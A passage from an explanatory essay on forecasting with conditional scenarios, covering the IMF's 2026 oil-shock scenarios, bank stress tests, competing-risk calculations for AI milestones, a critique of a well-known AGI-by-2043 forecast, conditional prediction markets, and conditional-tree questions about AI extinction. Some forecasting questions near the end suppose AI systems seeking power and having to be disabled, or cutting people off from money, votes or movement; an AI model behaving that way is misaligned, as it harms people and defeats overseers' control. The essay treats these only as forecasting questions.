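| April (reference) | Mid-2026 | $82 | 3.1%, 3.2% | 4.4%, 3.7% |
| July | March 2027 | $89 | 3.0%, 3.4% | 4.7%, 3.9% |
| October | October 2027 | $96 | 3.1%, 3.4% | 4.7%, 4.1% |

A reader in April who knew that oil would average $96 might have interpolated about three quarters of the way from the reference case to the adverse one, which would have given growth of about 2.6% and inflation of about 5.2%. The October forecast has growth 0.5 points higher and inflation 0.5 points lower than that estimate.

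*AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) attributes the resilience to strong investment in AI, which offset the energy shock and led the IMF to raise its forecasts for suppliers of AI hardware such as South Korea and Malaysia. But adjustment in the oil market was probably at least as important. The IMF estimated that the closure would have cut world growth by 0.9 points in 2026 if nobody had adapted, Xinhua reports. Gulf producers rerouted their oil, others pumped more, and companies and governments drew down their stocks. The world economy also needs less oil than it used to. Together these reduced the loss to about 0.3 points, so AI investment had much less to offset. The World Bank's *The global economy has been resilient — so far* also credits the energy market's rapid adjustment, along with AI investment and government support.

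Most of the adverse scenario's other assumptions did not come true. It assumed gas prices in Europe and Asia would be 160% above the January forecast. By July, according to the IMF, they had risen about 25% in Europe and 50% in Asia since the start of the war. Expected inflation for 2027 had moved little, and financial conditions had eased since early April. It is hard to say which of the three cases occurred, because the length of the disruption matches the severe scenario, the oil price is close to the adverse one, and inflation expectations and borrowing costs had stayed nearer to the reference forecast.

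### What a match at 3.1% can show

The IMF's reference forecast of 3.1% growth in 2026 was conditional on a short war. The war was long, so that forecast remains untested, even though the October forecast is also 3.1%. An overall forecast of 3.1% would be accurate if growth turns out near that figure, but the IMF did not present its reference forecast as an overall forecast.

Large errors for individual countries also cancelled out. In April the IMF expected Saudi Arabia's economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, and in October it expected a contraction of 3.3%. First-quarter growth in the four leading net exporters of AI hardware exceeded the April forecast by an average of 4.4 percentage points at an annual rate, while growth in the rest of the world fell 0.3 points short. In October the IMF cut its forecasts for nearly half of all economies. A plan for one country based on the April figures could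 have been badly wrong even though the world total hardly changed.

The comparison is less reassuring for inflation. October's forecast for 2026 is 0.3 points above the reference forecast and 0.7 points below the adverse scenario, but its forecast for 2027 is 4.1%, above the adverse scenario's 3.9%. A longer closure seems to have spread the price rises over more time. The actual figures for both years are still unknown, and the IMF has already revised its estimate of 2025 growth from 3.4% in April to 3.5% in July. The October forecast may also prove wrong, because it depends on an assumption about when the strait will reopen.

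A better test would put the oil prices, gas prices and financial conditions that actually occurred into the April model and compare its forecast with actual growth. The IMF has done something similar for 2025. In April of that year, after large rises in US tariffs, it forecast world growth of 2.8%, and actual growth was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using simulations, the IMF attributed about a quarter of the difference to tariffs doing less harm than it had assumed, and the rest to easier finance, government spending and AI investment. So even a perfect forecast of tariffs would have removed only about 0.15 points of the error. This kind of test is weakened by hindsight, because economists who already know the outcome can usually find enough causes to explain it.

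### Stress tests and the Bernanke review

Bank regulators have long used scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In its annual stress test, the US Federal Reserve describes a severe recession and calculates how much each large bank would lose. The 2025 scenario had unemployment rising to 10% and house prices falling by a third. The Fed estimated that 22 banks would together lose about $550 billion and that their main capital ratio would fall from 13.4% to 11.6%, above the 4.5% minimum. It uses the results to decide how much capital each bank must hold.

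In a conditional projection, the economist fixes one path and infers the others, whereas in a stress test the Fed chooses the paths of all the main variables and uses judgement to keep them consistent. The test is meant to find out whether banks would survive a recession, so the Fed has to decide how severe a recession to test but doesn't need to know how likely it is. Under its guidelines, unemployment should rise by 3 to 5 percentage points, or by more if needed to reach 10%. The test is therefore harsher when unemployment is low, which is also when banks may be tempted to lend too freely.

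A scenario built around the wrong kind of shock can miss a serious weakness. The Fed's severe stress-test scenario for 2022 had short-term interest rates near zero. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the stress test, but a scenario with low rates would not have exposed its main weakness even if it had been.

Central banks have also become keener to use scenarios to explain their forecasts. After the inflation errors of 2021 and 2022, the Bank of England commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who reported in April 2024. For years the Bank had published fan charts, which show a central forecast inside shaded bands of decreasing probability. Bernanke recommended dropping them because the Bank could communicate most of what they conveyed more directly. He wanted it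 to publish selected scenarios beside the central forecast, so that people could see how the Bank might respond if events took a different course. In May 2025 the Bank published one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation.

A fan chart shows how likely each range of outcomes is but not what would cause it. When a central bank replaces its fan charts with scenarios, readers learn more about possible causes but less about probabilities, which scenarios usually don't include.

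### Should a scenario have a probability?

The IMF gave no probability for its adverse or severe scenario, but it did publish probabilities for growth and inflation. Its April report gave a 25% chance that world growth in 2026 would be below 2% and a 38% chance that inflation would exceed 5%. The IMF calculated these chances by drawing shocks from the historical record, sampling bad years more often than they had occurred and emphasizing the oil crises of the 1970s. Growth has been below 2% in only four years since 1980, or about 9% of the time, so the IMF's 25% is nearly three times the historical rate.

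The severe scenario has growth of 2.0%, and the IMF thought there was a one-in-four chance of even lower growth, from all causes combined. Readers who took "severe" to mean a remote possibility would have misunderstood the IMF's view of the risks. The IMF gave this probability only in a box near the end of the chapter.

Forecasters have good reasons not to assign a probability to a detailed scenario. Every added detail makes the scenario less likely, and the probability that oil, gas, expectations and borrowing costs all follow the stated paths exactly is practically zero. Even a looser version is hard to assess. If each of the four has a 50% chance of becoming at least as bad as in the scenario, the chance that all of them do is about 6% if they are independent and 50% if they always move together. In 2026 oil nearly reached its adverse level while gas did not come close, so the links were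 weaker than the scenario implied.

Some forecasters object to assigning probabilities at all. The IMF called the war's duration, intensity and scope "inherently unpredictable". Climate researchers had a similar argument in 2001, after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for future emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, argued that emissions depend on human choices and that nobody can estimate their probabilities the way scientists do for physical quantities. Publishing a probability can also do harm, since a central bank that announced a 30% chance of a banking crisis might help to start one.

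The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to the IPCC's approach, arguing that people who use scenarios will assign probabilities anyway, with less knowledge than the experts. Later events support him. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that researchers often presented a very high emissions path as "business as usual", although it had become increasingly unlikely. Decisions also depend on the probability. If protection against a $10 million loss costs $1 million, a company that wants to minimise its expected costs should buy it only if the chance of the loss exceeds 10%, which it cannot judge from a description of the loss alone. The IMF's statement that its worse scenarios become more likely as fighting continues is too vague to score.

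The case for probabilities is stronger, provided that they apply to events and ranges rather than to every detail of a scenario. In April 2026 the IMF could have estimated the probability that the strait would reopen by the end of June, between July and December, or later. It could then have used its three cases to illustrate what each reopening date might mean for growth and inflation. By July, readers would have known whether the strait had reopened by the end of June. They could also have judged the growth forecast for a closure lasting into 2027. If that forecast had been the severe scenario's 2.0%, it would now look about a percentage point too low.

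## Combining the cases into one forecast

When the outcome is a single number, such as next year's growth, a forecaster needs only a probability for each case to combine them. A forecast of when something will happen also has to account for the order of events, because a war in 2034 can't delay a milestone that AI reached in 2031. Forecasters who ignore the order and multiply the chance of the milestone by the chance of a peaceful decade can get a probability that is far too low.

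### A milestone with a shock on the way

Consider a milestone with a yearly hazard of 10% and a shock with a yearly hazard of 3%. If the shock comes first, the milestone's hazard falls to 4%, perhaps because chips become scarce. At most one shock can happen, and nothing else changes the hazards. Treating them as continuous rates, the chance of reaching the milestone within ten years if no shock is possible is 1 − e^(−0.10 × 10) = 63.2%. (A separate 10% chance in each year would give 65%.)

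Let a be the milestone's hazard before a shock, s the hazard of the shock and b the milestone's hazard after it. There are two ways to reach year t without the milestone. Either neither event has happened, which has probability e^(−(a+s)t), or the shock struck in some earlier year u and the milestone then failed to arrive in the remaining t − u years. Adding up the second possibility over every value of u gives

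P(no milestone by t) = e^(−(a+s)t) + s/(a+s−b) × [e^(−bt) − e^(−(a+s)t)].

If the shock makes no difference, b equals a and the formula reduces to e^(−at), as it should. With the figures above, the chance of no milestone in ten years is 0.273 + 0.133 = 40.5%, so the chance of the milestone is 59.5%. If the shock rules the milestone out for good, b is zero, and the chance of the milestone becomes

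a/(a+s) × [1 − e^(−(a+s)t)] = 56.0%.

| What the forecaster calculates | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| The milestone arrives, with no shock possible | 63.2% |
| The milestone arrives, and a shock would slow progress | 59.5% |
| The milestone arrives, and a shock would rule it out | 56.0% |
| 63.2% times the 74.1% chance of ten shock-free years | 46.8% |

Out of 1,000 such decades, the milestone comes before any shock in about 560, the shock comes first in 168, and neither happens in 272. Without the shock, the milestone would have arrived in time in 72 of the 168, so the forecast is 63.2% without shocks and 56.0% if a shock stops progress. If a shock only slows progress, the milestone still arrives in time in 35 of the 168, which raises the forecast from 56.0% to 59.5%.

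The 46.8% is too low as a forecast of the milestone. In 91 of the 560 decades in which the milestone comes first, a shock follows before the decade ends. Multiplying by the chance of ten shock-free years excludes those 91 decades, as well as the 35 in which the milestone arrives after a shock. The result is the probability that the milestone arrives and the whole decade passes without a shock.

The mistake is easier to see with a longer horizon. Over 30 years, the correct chance with a shock that slows progress is 88.6%, but the product is 38.6%. That is lower than the product for ten years, but a milestone cannot be less likely to have arrived by 2056 than by 2036.

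Medical statisticians deal with the same problem when a patient may die of something else before the event they are studying. The usual estimate sets such deaths aside, and researchers have read the result as a probability "in an ideal world where the other types of events do not exist", according to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*. In the example, that probability is 63.2%. The 56.0% corresponds to cumulative incidence, which counts an event only if no competing event came before it. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns that the remainder, here 44%, includes both people who had neither event and people who had the competing event first.

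The illness-death model, which *Reflection on modern methods* (2021) describes, is the closest medical equivalent for shocks that slow progress without ending it. Patients start healthy and may die directly or fall ill first, and illness changes their risk of dying. In a forecast, the shock corresponds to illness and the milestone to death. In the model, the risk of dying after falling ill can also depend on when the illness began. A forecaster who assumes that other countries will have built more chip factories by 2040 can therefore treat a war over Taiwan as less damaging in that year than in 2028.

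### Delays, accelerations and late dates

A shock can have a large effect on the late part of a forecast while hardly moving its median, so reporting only the median can leave out most of the shock's effect. In the example, the median arrival time is 6.9 years without the shock and 7.5 years with it, but the time needed for a 90% chance of arrival rises from 23 years to about 33. If the shock rules out the milestone permanently, the overall chance of arrival never exceeds 77%.

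Many shocks cause a delay and then wear off. If the shock stopped all progress for three years and the hazard then returned to 10%, the ten-year chance would be 60.3%. A shock may also speed up progress. If it started a government crash programme that raised the hazard to 20%, the chance would be 66.9%, higher than with no shock. A forecaster who thinks a war has an 80% chance of cutting the hazard to 4% and a 20% chance of raising it to 20% should put the chance of reaching the milestone at 61.0%. The possible gain from a higher hazard offsets about a quarter of the expected loss from a lower one.

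A simulation is usually easier than a formula because the risk of a shock changes over time and more than one kind of shock is possible. The forecaster draws a date for the milestone from the forecast that assumes no shock, then draws a date for each kind of shock. If a shock comes first, the program redraws the remaining wait from the forecast for that case. After many thousands of runs, the share of runs in which the milestone arrives by a given date is the overall forecast for that date. The draws can also include links between shocks, for instance by making a depression more likely once a war has begun.

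The arrival date drawn at the start must exclude shocks. Forecasters often estimate a hazard from how long earlier technologies took, and those technologies went through wars and recessions too. In the example, a hazard estimated from a record that already included the shock would be about 9.0% instead of 10%. Applying the shock again to that figure, with the same proportional slowdown, gives 55.9% instead of the correct 59.5%.

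### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used multiplication throughout their well-known AI forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They defined transformative artificial general intelligence as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, which they took to be $25 an hour, and that companies have already deployed at scale. They wrote the paper for a contest whose judges had put the chance of such AI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a background in semiconductor physics.

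They listed ten necessary steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. Five were technical: inventing the algorithms (60%), finding a way for AI to learn faster than people (40%), cutting the running cost below $25 an hour (16%), building cheap and capable robots (60%), and making enough chips and electricity (46%). The product of these is 1.1%. The other five were avoiding "derailments", events that would push the milestone past the deadline.

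| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | As AI improves, fears about jobs and national security will lead governments to act |
| Delay caused by AI | 90% | Advanced but expensive AI might warn people to slow down |
| War | 70% | A 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, with a 75% chance that it causes enough delay |
| Pandemic | 90% | A 5% chance of enough delay from a natural pandemic and 5% from an engineered one |
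| Depression | 95% | A 10% chance of a depression within 20 years, half of which would cause enough delay |

The chance of avoiding all five is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 38%, which lowers the probability from 1.1% to 0.4%. The chance of avoiding wars, pandemics and depressions is 60%, and the chance of avoiding both kinds of deliberate slowdown is 63%.

The war estimate had the most support. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected forecasts that implied a 36% to 71% chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan within 15 years, and others that put the chance of a world war or great-power war by 2043 at 20% to 45%. They leaned towards lower figures, about 30% and 10%, because their own lifetimes had been fairly peaceful. But they settled on 40% for a severe war of any kind because they expected AI to make war more likely. A rival that saw the United States close to building advanced AI might fear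 for its exports and security, and attack while it still could.

Their figure for natural pandemics started from an 18% chance of one as severe as the 1918 influenza within 20 years. To get this, they applied the tripling of risk that Marani and colleagues projected for the coming decades to the whole period, then rounded up to 1% a year. The average rate of one such pandemic every 400 years would give about 5% over the same 20 years.

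Multiplying the five figures gives the right answer only if they are conditional on one another, because wars can cause depressions and pandemics can lead to new laws. If each derailment were estimated separately, the chance of avoiding all five could be anywhere from 15%, if no two ever occurred together, to 70%, if they overlapped as much as possible. Sanders said the two had tried to estimate each on the assumption that the others did not occur.

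### What has happened since 2023

The deadline is still 16 years away, but some of the paper's inputs already look too low. In early 2023 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold about $4 billion of data-centre products a quarter. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that sales had grown by about 50% a year and thought it "aggressive" to assume this would continue until 2042. At that rate, quarterly sales would have reached about $12 billion by late 2025, but Nvidia reported $51 billion. Higher prices account for part of the increase, so the number of chips sold grew less than revenue did.

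Software has also improved quickly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI assistance doubles coding speed. The update also cites an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic that averaged a fourfold speed-up, and a study by the research group METR that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. AI driving has advanced too. The paper used it as an example of how hard it is to make AI reliable, but Waymo now sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities.

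The paper's definition requires AI to be able to do nearly all work, though, and the evidence on everyday work is more mixed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. Researchers have tried to measure this by having AI manage simulated vending machines and a real café and shop, with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. 80,000 Hours lists the difference between tidy and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting such AI.

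The 2026 war with Iran closed one of the world's main energy routes, but investment in AI stayed strong. Unlike the kind of war considered in the paper, it left Taiwan's factories running. If the risk of a severe war is the same every year, the paper's 40% chance over 20 years implies about a 34% chance over the remaining 16.

Faster progress also leaves less time for a derailment to happen before the milestone is reached. For this reason, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders told readers who expected the milestone within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially. Spread evenly over time, their 62% chance of some derailment is a hazard of about 5% a year. If the milestone were otherwise due at the end of 2032, the chance of a derailment before then would be 25%. Most of those derailments would not matter, because it would take a ten-year delay for the milestone to miss the deadline.

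### Do long chains always give low numbers?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticised this style of forecasting in 2016, calling it the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

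Yudkowsky described three errors. Forecasters don't update enough on the supposed success of earlier stages, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. The effect of the third error is easy to underestimate, because moderate changes at each stage can greatly change the combined probability. In an article quoted in MetaFilter's *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver later wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Six equal stages give about 2% if each has a probability of 50%, and 10% to 15% if each has a probability of 68% to 73%.

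Failing to update can distort a forecast even more. Imagine five steps that all depend on cheap computing power, which has a 50% chance of arriving. Each step has a 90% chance of success if it arrives and 10% if it doesn't. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the five chances together gives 3%. The true chance that all five succeed is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or 30%, because if the first step succeeds, cheap computing has probably arrived, which raises the second step's chance to 82%.

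The multiplication rule is valid for any number of steps if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method on these grounds after Yudkowsky criticized his estimate of the chance that people frozen after death will one day be revived. Kaufman had made his figures conditional and thought there was only one plausible route to revival. He noted that businesses routinely estimate sales in stages, from first visit to purchase, and that two examples were too few to prove a fallacy. But he conceded that it is very hard to imagine having seen the earlier steps succeed. In his first version, the entries for "other" reasons had added up to a 75% chance of failure.

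Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discussed Silver's mistake in their paper. They wrote that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds" but argued that they had avoided the usual errors. They clearly did so when combining their estimates of a 51% chance of making enough chips and a 57% chance of building enough power plants. Multiplying the two would give 29%, but both depend on how much computing power the AI turns out to need, so they worked through seven levels of need and found a joint chance of 46%.

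They were less thorough about the previous step. If AI is already cheap to run, it probably needs little computing power, so the lower chip requirements are more likely. Yet they gave equal weight to all seven levels of chip requirements, up to more than a billion silicon wafers. Leaving out the three highest levels raises the probability from 46% to 79%. Critics also noted that a depression is less likely, and less likely to stop investment, in a world where AI is already doing a large share of the work. Sanders agreed about a world with cheap AI everywhere but said the estimates mostly concerned the years before that.

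A forecast may count part of the same risk twice, first in the estimates for the technical steps and again as an outside shock. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the chip shortage of 2020–2023, which began when carmakers cancelled orders during the pandemic, to show how slowly chip production grows. The shortage is good evidence about how long factories take to build. But to the extent that the pandemic caused it, a forecaster who lowers the chip estimate because of the shortage and then subtracts a risk of pandemics has double-counted part of that risk.

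### Derailed from what?

One critic found the order of the steps inconsistent. If the five technical steps succeed by 2043, they probably do so shortly before then, which leaves little time for a later war to derail anything. If the derailments can happen earlier, the paper should not assume that advanced AI already exists when it estimates the risk of war. The same critic argued that heavy regulation would have slowed the technical steps, so their success is evidence that no such regulation was imposed.

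Sanders replied that the technical steps gave the chance of reaching the milestone if nothing derailed it, and the derailment steps gave the chance of staying on course in a world that would otherwise reach it. That definition is sound, and it answers the point about regulation because it no longer requires the technical steps to have succeeded in a world with regulation. The worked example has the same structure, with 63.2% of decades reaching the milestone if there is no shock. If shocks only slow progress, 94% of those decades still reach it, which gives 59.5%. If a shock rules the milestone out, the second factor is 89%. The 46.8% figure was wrong because it used 74%, the chance of no shock in the whole decade, as the second factor.

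The size of that error depends on when the milestone would otherwise arrive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if it came by 2043, it would most probably come in the last five years. With a 3% yearly hazard, a shock has a 45% chance of striking within 20 years and a 43% chance of striking before a milestone due in year 19, so using the whole period makes little difference. The chance of a shock before a milestone due in year 7 is only 19%. They also accounted for delay properly in their estimate for 2100. They raised the chance of avoiding all five derailments to 72%, even though wars and pandemics would have far longer to occur, because a delay of a decade or two would rarely push the milestone past 2100.

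The objection about war is partly right. Sanders answered that expensive AI would exist well before cheap AI, and that a rival might attack in between. This justifies assuming a higher risk of war once expensive AI exists, but not before.

Sanders readily accepted the objection about Taiwan. The paper assumed both that the world would massively expand chip production and that a war over Taiwan would still cut off most of the supply, as it would have in 2023. New factories elsewhere would make the war less harmful. If the hazard in the worked example fell only to 7% after the shock, instead of 4%, the ten-year chance would be 61.5%, and the shock would lower that chance by less than half as much. Increasing the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 85% raises the paper's forecast only from 0.4% to 0.5%.

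The two deliberate slowdowns raise a different difficulty, because governments would regulate in response to AI progress. Regulation is therefore an outside shock only in a model that leaves out politics. A government deciding whether to regulate also needs to know what will happen if it doesn't, much as Congress needs a budget forecast under current law. A forecast for that purpose should leave the probability of regulation out of the product and state that it assumes the government won't regulate.

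### Gains that the chain leaves out

All five of the paper's social and economic steps can only lower the forecast. But an invasion of Taiwan could start an international race to build AI, and a boom could raise investment just as a depression could cut it. One critic thought there was about a 20% chance that an invasion would make the milestone more likely. Another proposed adding "rerailments", events that would put the world on course for the milestone when it otherwise was not. The suggested events were a race between countries, scientific breakthroughs by expensive AI, and an investment boom.

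If each event had a 5% chance and they were independent, at least one would happen in 14% of the futures that were not on course, and the overall forecast would rise from 0.4% to about 14.5%. Even at 1% each, it would be 3.3%. Sanders replied that the two had not explicitly assigned probability to such events, and that doing so was reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

| Change to the paper's figures | Forecast for 2043 |
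|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| War derails AI with a chance of 15% instead of 30% | 0.5% |
| Enough chips and power with a chance of 79% instead of 46% | 0.7% |
| No derailments at all | 1.1% |
| Three rerailments at 1% each | 3.3% |
| Three rerailments at 5% each | 14.5% |

The omission matters because the starting figure is low. Harmful shocks can lower a 1.1% forecast by at most 1.1 percentage points, while helpful ones can raise it by almost 99. The two-rate model gives the same result with less generous assumptions. A 1.1% chance over 20 years is a hazard of about 0.05% a year. If an event with a 0.5% chance of happening each year would raise that hazard to 5% a year, the 20-year chance of the milestone becomes 4.5%.

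*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how adding helpful events can also distort a forecast. A long list of alternative routes pushes a probability towards one, just as a long list of necessary steps pushes it towards zero. Ten independent rerailments at 5% each would put 40% of the off-course futures back on course. The three proposed ones are closely linked, since a breakthrough by expensive AI could easily set off both a boom and a race. If they always came together, they would add 5 points instead of 14. Each must also put the world on course by 2043, which would be hard if most futures miss that date by decades, as the paper's technical estimates imply.

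## Asking conditional questions and reading the answers

To combine cases, a forecaster needs one forecast with the shock and another without it. People can supply both through paired questions on a forecasting website, bets that are void if the condition isn't met, or interviews that link a distant outcome to earlier events. Even accurate answers are easy to misread, because the difference between the forecasts with and without a war usually isn't the effect of the war.

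### Paired questions

Since February 2023, Metaculus has let users link two of its yes-or-no questions into a conditional pair. The "parent" question supplies the condition and the "child" question supplies the outcome. Forecasters estimate the child's probability twice, once for each answer to the parent. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters gave Google's owner, Alphabet, a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value by 2025 if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5% of the search market by March 2024, and a 44% chance if it did not. Metaculus later allowed child questions about a number or a date, but the parent must still be a yes-or-no question.

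Once the parent question resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecast whose condition was not met and scores the other as an ordinary forecast. The overall forecast for the child question must lie between the two conditional forecasts, so a separate forecast of 60% for Alphabet's decline would contradict this pair however likely the Bing outcome was.

### Bets that become void

Markets can supply the same figures. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), imagines betting $9 against $1 that carbon emissions will rise over the next ten years if a proposed treaty becomes law. If the treaty does not become law, both sides get their money back. Because of the refund, traders don't have to consider how likely the treaty is. If the market settles at those odds, they imply a 90% chance that emissions will rise, given the treaty.

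*Conditional Markets* (2002), a set of lecture slides by the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, shows how to get conditional probabilities without refunds, using the prices of shares in combinations of events. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the United States moves troops costs 20 cents, and a share that pays $1 if it moves them and war follows costs 6 cents. The chance of war given a troop movement is then 6/20 = 30%. A trader can also reproduce a refundable bet by spending 6 cents on the second share and 24 cents on shares that pay out if the troops stay. The trader then receives $1 if the troops move and war follows, nothing if they move and peace follows, and the original 30 cents if they stay. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) recommends replacing refundable bets with such markets.

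Refunds make correcting a wrong price less profitable. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of the play-money market Manifold, describes a 50-cent contract that a trader thinks is worth 80 cents, with an even chance of a refund. The expected profit is 15 cents, or 30%, while a savings account paying 4% would earn about 22% over five years. The newsletter concludes that the bet isn't worthwhile, which seems too strong for these figures. But if the condition were a war with a 10% chance, the expected profit would drop to 6%. Prices conditional on rare shocks can therefore stay badly wrong even when traders notice the error.

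### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed conditional trees to find out which near-term events would most help forecasters predict a distant one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the method to forecast whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defining extinction as a world population below 5,000.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would change that estimate considerably. The interviewee gave a new estimate assuming the event had happened, then usually went on to another event at a later date, building up a branch of the tree. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters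 spent about a minute on each, and the researchers chose a shorter list for closer study, at about 20 minutes a question.

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues measured how much each answer would be expected to change a forecaster's belief. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which economists also use to measure how far a scenario departs from normal conditions. If p is the present probability of the distant outcome and q the probability after learning the answer, the size of the change is

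D(q) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A question's value is the average of D over its two possible answers, weighted by how likely each answer is. Dividing that value by the highest value any question could have, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the question is expected to remove.

Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance. A warning sign with a 20% chance of appearing would raise that estimate to 30%, and its absence would lower the estimate to 5%. Learning whether the sign appears would remove, on average, about 14% of the uncertainty about the disaster. A stronger sign that would raise the estimate to 60%, but has only a 1% chance of appearing, would remove about 2%.

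For comparison, McCaslin and colleagues took ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. These are the superforecasters' average scores for some of them.

| Question | Origin | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response? | Interviews | 6.3% |
| Will AI systems cut many people off from their money, votes or freedom of movement? | Interviews | 3.6% |
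| Will developers have to disable an AI that seeks power? | Interviews | 1.6% |
| Will a project to align very advanced AI succeed? | Websites | 0.3% |
| Will AI pass a demanding version of the Turing test? | Websites | 0.3% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from interviews were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant. The popular questions were easy to beat because they had not been written as warning signs of extinction. Even the best question left about 94% of the uncertainty unresolved.

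The superforecasters gave extinction an average chance of 0.25%, and a separate group of 11 experts gave it 17%. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, both groups considered the one about money, votes and movement the most informative. A positive answer would multiply the superforecasters' estimate by 13 and the experts' by 1.9. A 13-fold rise was impossible for the experts because it would put their average above 100%. Experts learned more than superforecasters from questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI, while superforecasters preferred questions about visible harm.

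Individual opinions had a large influence on these rankings. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that one strongly positive view raised the ranking of the question about money, votes and movement, and that for every question, at least one person in each group learned little or nothing. A question they had picked at random from the bottom half of the early rankings came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody can compare this with how much they actually do until the questions start to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since paired the four most informative warning signs with the extinction question so that others can forecast them.

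### What makes a condition usable

A usable condition has a threshold, a deadline, a judge and a fixed place in the order of events. McCaslin and colleagues had to replace "many people" with figures in their question about money, votes and movement. One way the answer can be yes is if AI systems restrict the movements of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months. The threshold also has to match what readers care about. The Manifold newsletter gives the hypothetical example of a question about war with Venezuela that counts an attack on any ship that has left the country. The answer could be yes without anything most people would call a war.

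Time zones and official sources matter when scores or money depend on the answer. Metaculus uses Coordinated Universal Time unless the question specifies another zone, and only its administrators can resolve public questions. They mark a question "ambiguous" if the facts remain unclear, which could easily happen in wartime. *Mantic Monday* explains that bettors use "rulescuck", a rude term, for someone who foresees an event but loses the bet on a technicality in the rules.

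Question writers often neglect the order of events. One pair that Metaculus suggested at the launch was about whether the United States would go to war with China by 2035 if China's economy overtook America's by 2030. The war could come first, even though its deadline is later. A war in 2027 could damage the American economy enough for China's to overtake it, and would then be counted as a war that followed the overtaking. A pair about a Taiwan war and an AI milestone could avoid this problem as follows.

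| | Too loose | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A major war over Taiwan | At least 1,000 battle deaths in one calendar year in fighting between China and Taiwan |
| Deadline | Soon | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 |
| Judge | The person who wrote the question | The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's count |
| Order | The milestone arrives by 2035 | The milestone first arrives between 2030 and 2035, and an earlier arrival cancels both forecasts |

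The no-war forecast in this pair still allows for a war that starts in 2031, so readers should not combine it with the probability of a peaceful decade.

Some questions are meant to measure a shock's effect directly. The Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* stood at 18% in December 2025 and refunds all bets if there is no war. If there is a war, the creator plans to resolve the market using Metaculus forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, but is open to changing the rules. Those forecasts already include some risk of war and would also shift with other news after the outbreak, so a change in the forecast date would not isolate the war's effect. As one user commented, nobody can observe what would have happened without the war.

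### Why the gap is not the effect

Suppose forecasters can't yet tell whether AI is developing fast or slowly, and give each even odds. War is more likely if AI is developing fast, perhaps because a rival fears being left behind. In either case, a war cuts the chance of reaching a milestone by a third.

| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of the milestone without war | 90% | 30% |
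| Chance of the milestone with war | 60% | 20% |

Of 1,000 possible futures, 500 are fast and 500 are slow. War breaks out in 150 of the fast futures, 90 of which reach the milestone, and in 50 of the slow ones, 10 of which reach it. The correct forecast given war is therefore 100/200 = 50%. Among the 800 futures without war, 315 fast ones and 135 slow ones reach the milestone, so the forecast without war is 450/800 = 56%, only 6 points higher.

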